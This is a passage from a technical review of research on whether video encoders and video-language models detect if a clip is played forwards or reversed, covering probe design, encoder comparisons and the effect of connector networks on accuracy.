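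The type of probe probably explains much of the disagreement. The classifier in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* takes a weighted average of all the tokens, with no term for when each one occurred. An encoder that handles frames separately produces the same tokens for a clip and its reversal, only in a different order, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder merges neighbouring frames in pairs, but Sethuraman and colleagues found that it treats the two frames of a pair almost identically and has no attention between pairs.

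*RESUME* (2026), a paper on processing video more efficiently, compares different ways of reading the same frozen features. Suppose one feature is 0 for an empty pan and 1 for a pan of milk, and its values over four frames are 0, 1, 1, 1. Reversing the clip gives 1, 1, 1, 0, and the average is 0.75 in both cases. If each change is multiplied by the step at which it happened, the original clip gives +1 × 1 = 1 and the reversed clip gives −1 × 3 = −3. Only a readout that tracks time in this way reliably separated clips from their reversals. A frame-by-frame encoder therefore leaves the language model to compare frames, and Qwen3-VL's answers about moving direction show that a language model can do this.

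Encoders that process frames together differ in how they respond to reversed clips. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, trained a classifier to name actions from the output of four frozen video encoders, then reversed the clips. Their score multiplies the share of changed predictions that switched to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, by the amount the encoder's output changed. V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2, which learns to reconstruct missing pixels, and nine times as high as VideoPrism. VideoPrism's predictions changed most often, but rarely to the opposite action, so a change in an encoder's output is weak evidence that it represents direction.

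A good encoder's signal can be lost before it reaches the language model. A complete model built on InternVideo2 scored 50.0% on the same clips, even after training on the task. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* attributes this to the connecting network, which compressed the video into a fixed set of tokens without preserving its sequence. With a simpler connector and 256 tokens in total, accuracy was 92.0% when the tokens covered 16 moments in coarse detail and 78.8% when they covered four moments in finer detail.

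The team's best model, which used more tokens and was trained further on reversed clips, scored 98.1%, well above the human score. The same training raised TVBench scores by at most 1.3 points.
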